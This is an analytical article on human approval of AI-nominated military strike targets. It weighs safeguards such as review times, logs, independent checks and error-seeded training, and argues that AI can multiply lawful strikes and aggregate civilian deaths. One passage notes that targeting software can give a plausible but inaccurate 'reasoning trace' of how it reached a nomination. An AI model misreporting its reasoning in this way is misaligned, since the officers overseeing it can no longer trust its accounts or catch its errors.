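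A force can take time to review each AI-recommended target and still work much faster than it did without AI. If preparing a target file used to take three hours and now takes three minutes, adding a ten-minute review would bring the total to 13 minutes, still almost 14 times as fast as before. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about ten hours each for 17 officers. The reviews would delay the campaign badly only if one commander had to do them all. A force could avoid that by letting more officers approve strikes, though some of them would be less experienced.

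Ten minutes is too long to wait when a launcher may fire within five, and the delay may get people killed. A sensible rule would allow quick approvals for such targets and require longer reviews for buildings that will still be there tomorrow. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports legislation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improves. That is reasonable if there is first evidence that approvers catch the system's errors, not just that the system makes fewer of them.

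### What each safeguard would change for the approver

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that one named person be accountable for each AI-supported attack and that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also want logs, legal reviews of the software and better training. Their memo reports no tests of these measures. The closest evidence for most safeguards comes from experiments on other tasks, often with civilians.

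A minimum review time would give the approver a chance to open the file. It would also limit the workload, since an officer who had to spend ten minutes on each nomination could review at most 60 in ten hours. But the extra time helps only if the approver has something to check. In the chatbot experiment, a deadline did not make people noticeably more deferential. No published study appears to have varied how long officers have to approve AI-nominated strikes.

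Access to source data would let an approver see that a translation is unchecked or a picture is ten years old. Israeli personnel judged intelligence from AI and from humans more similarly when they had such data, but the experiment could not show whether they approved better strikes. IAPS also wants systems to record their reasoning in a readable trace. A trace can mislead if it gives a plausible but inaccurate account of how the software reached its answer, which is presumably why the memo asks for "faithful" traces.

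In an independent second check, another person examines the target using other evidence, preferably without knowing what the software or the first reviewer concluded. For example, if each reviewer catches 60% of errors, the first lets through 40 of 100 wrong nominations, and an independent second reviewer lets through 16 of those. If the second reviewer sees the first approval and so catches only one in ten of the remaining errors, 36 get through. The medical experiment in which people kept repeating an AI's mistake after the AI was removed suggests that the second reviewer should not have worked with the same software for months. The full arrangement seems untested in targeting. It also takes staff time, and a hurried headquarters would probably drop it first.

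Every approver can formally refuse an attack, but officers in Gaza described superiors who shouted for more targets. For officers to have real authority to refuse, a refusal would need to require no permission and not count against their record. A force could also require a short written reason for each approval, rather than for each refusal. This has some experimental support, since people in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their performance. Nobody appears to have tested whether officers refuse more unsound AI nominations when their superiors protect those who refuse.

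Logs are mainly useful after a strike. During approval, they do little more than remind the approver that someone may later ask what they looked at. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Investigators cannot trace an error to its source without knowing this. The Senate committee's records of target selection would help, but they should also include what was on the approver's screen and which documents the approver opened. Whether keeping such logs makes approvers more careful is also untested.

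Incident reports could give approvers the kind of feedback that people in the estimation experiment needed before they discounted a bad adviser. The Senate committee wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a House measure would create a department-wide reporting system, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). The definition of a reportable incident matters because, if software passes on an outdated record exactly as designed, someone could argue that it did not fail and there is nothing to report.

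Training with deliberate errors would mix false target nominations into exercises and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. In the estimation experiment, people's reliance on the machine did not fully recover once it was accurate again, so too many errors in training could teach officers to ignore a good system. Officers who notice some errors may also still copy others, as people did in the medical task. The exercises should probably include cases in which the software is right and the officer's first impression is wrong, about as often as this happens with the real system. No study appears to have tested such training on people who approve strikes.

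### More lawful targets and less restraint

These safeguards all aim to stop bad approvals, but Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky worry about what happens when every approval is legally correct. International humanitarian law permits some attacks but never requires an army to carry them out. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, out of mercy or prudence or because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate the AI would find about 18,000 in a year. An army can then come closer to attacking every target the law permits, and destruction can grow enormously without breaking the law.

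The approver is badly placed to prevent this, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. Suppose that each strike is expected to kill two civilians and that a reasonable commander would accept those deaths given the target's value. A hundred such strikes would kill 200 civilians. Fifty a day for 60 days would kill 6,000, even though each strike met the same standard. A longer target list also presumably includes more low-ranking fighters. Strikes on them gain less and should be harder to justify, but an officer who sees one file at a time may not notice that the targets are becoming less valuable.

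Shereshevsky says that this argument is theoretical. It assumes that a shortage of targets used to restrain armies, which is probably truer of some wars than others. An army can still limit destruction by choosing not to attack most of the targets on the list, and may find other ways to cause destruction if it doesn't want to limit it.

One way Shany and Shereshevsky would tighten proportionality for AI-assisted strikes is to presume that a strike is illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. A high casualty estimate would then give the approver a reason to stop unless the attacker could justify going ahead. Alternatively, the law could permit these strikes only against high-value targets, which would remove most junior fighters from the target list before anyone had to review them.

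Shereshevsky concedes two difficulties. States would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and an army has a strong incentive to define the term broadly. The rule might also put more civilians in danger by encouraging the defending side to place its fighters among them, because a few more families in a building could push the expected harm over the threshold and protect everyone inside.

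Another problem is that the same strike, with the same expected deaths, would be presumed illegal if software had found the target but not if an analyst had. This might discourage armies from using tools that identify targets more accurately. Armies could also deny that AI had assisted, and the Pentagon's answer about Iraq suggests that outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Finally, a threshold for each strike does not limit the number of strikes. With a threshold of five deaths, none of the 3,000 strikes in the example above would trigger the presumption, although together they would kill 6,000 civilians. Limiting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets fits the argument about restraint better, because it would reduce the number of targets available.
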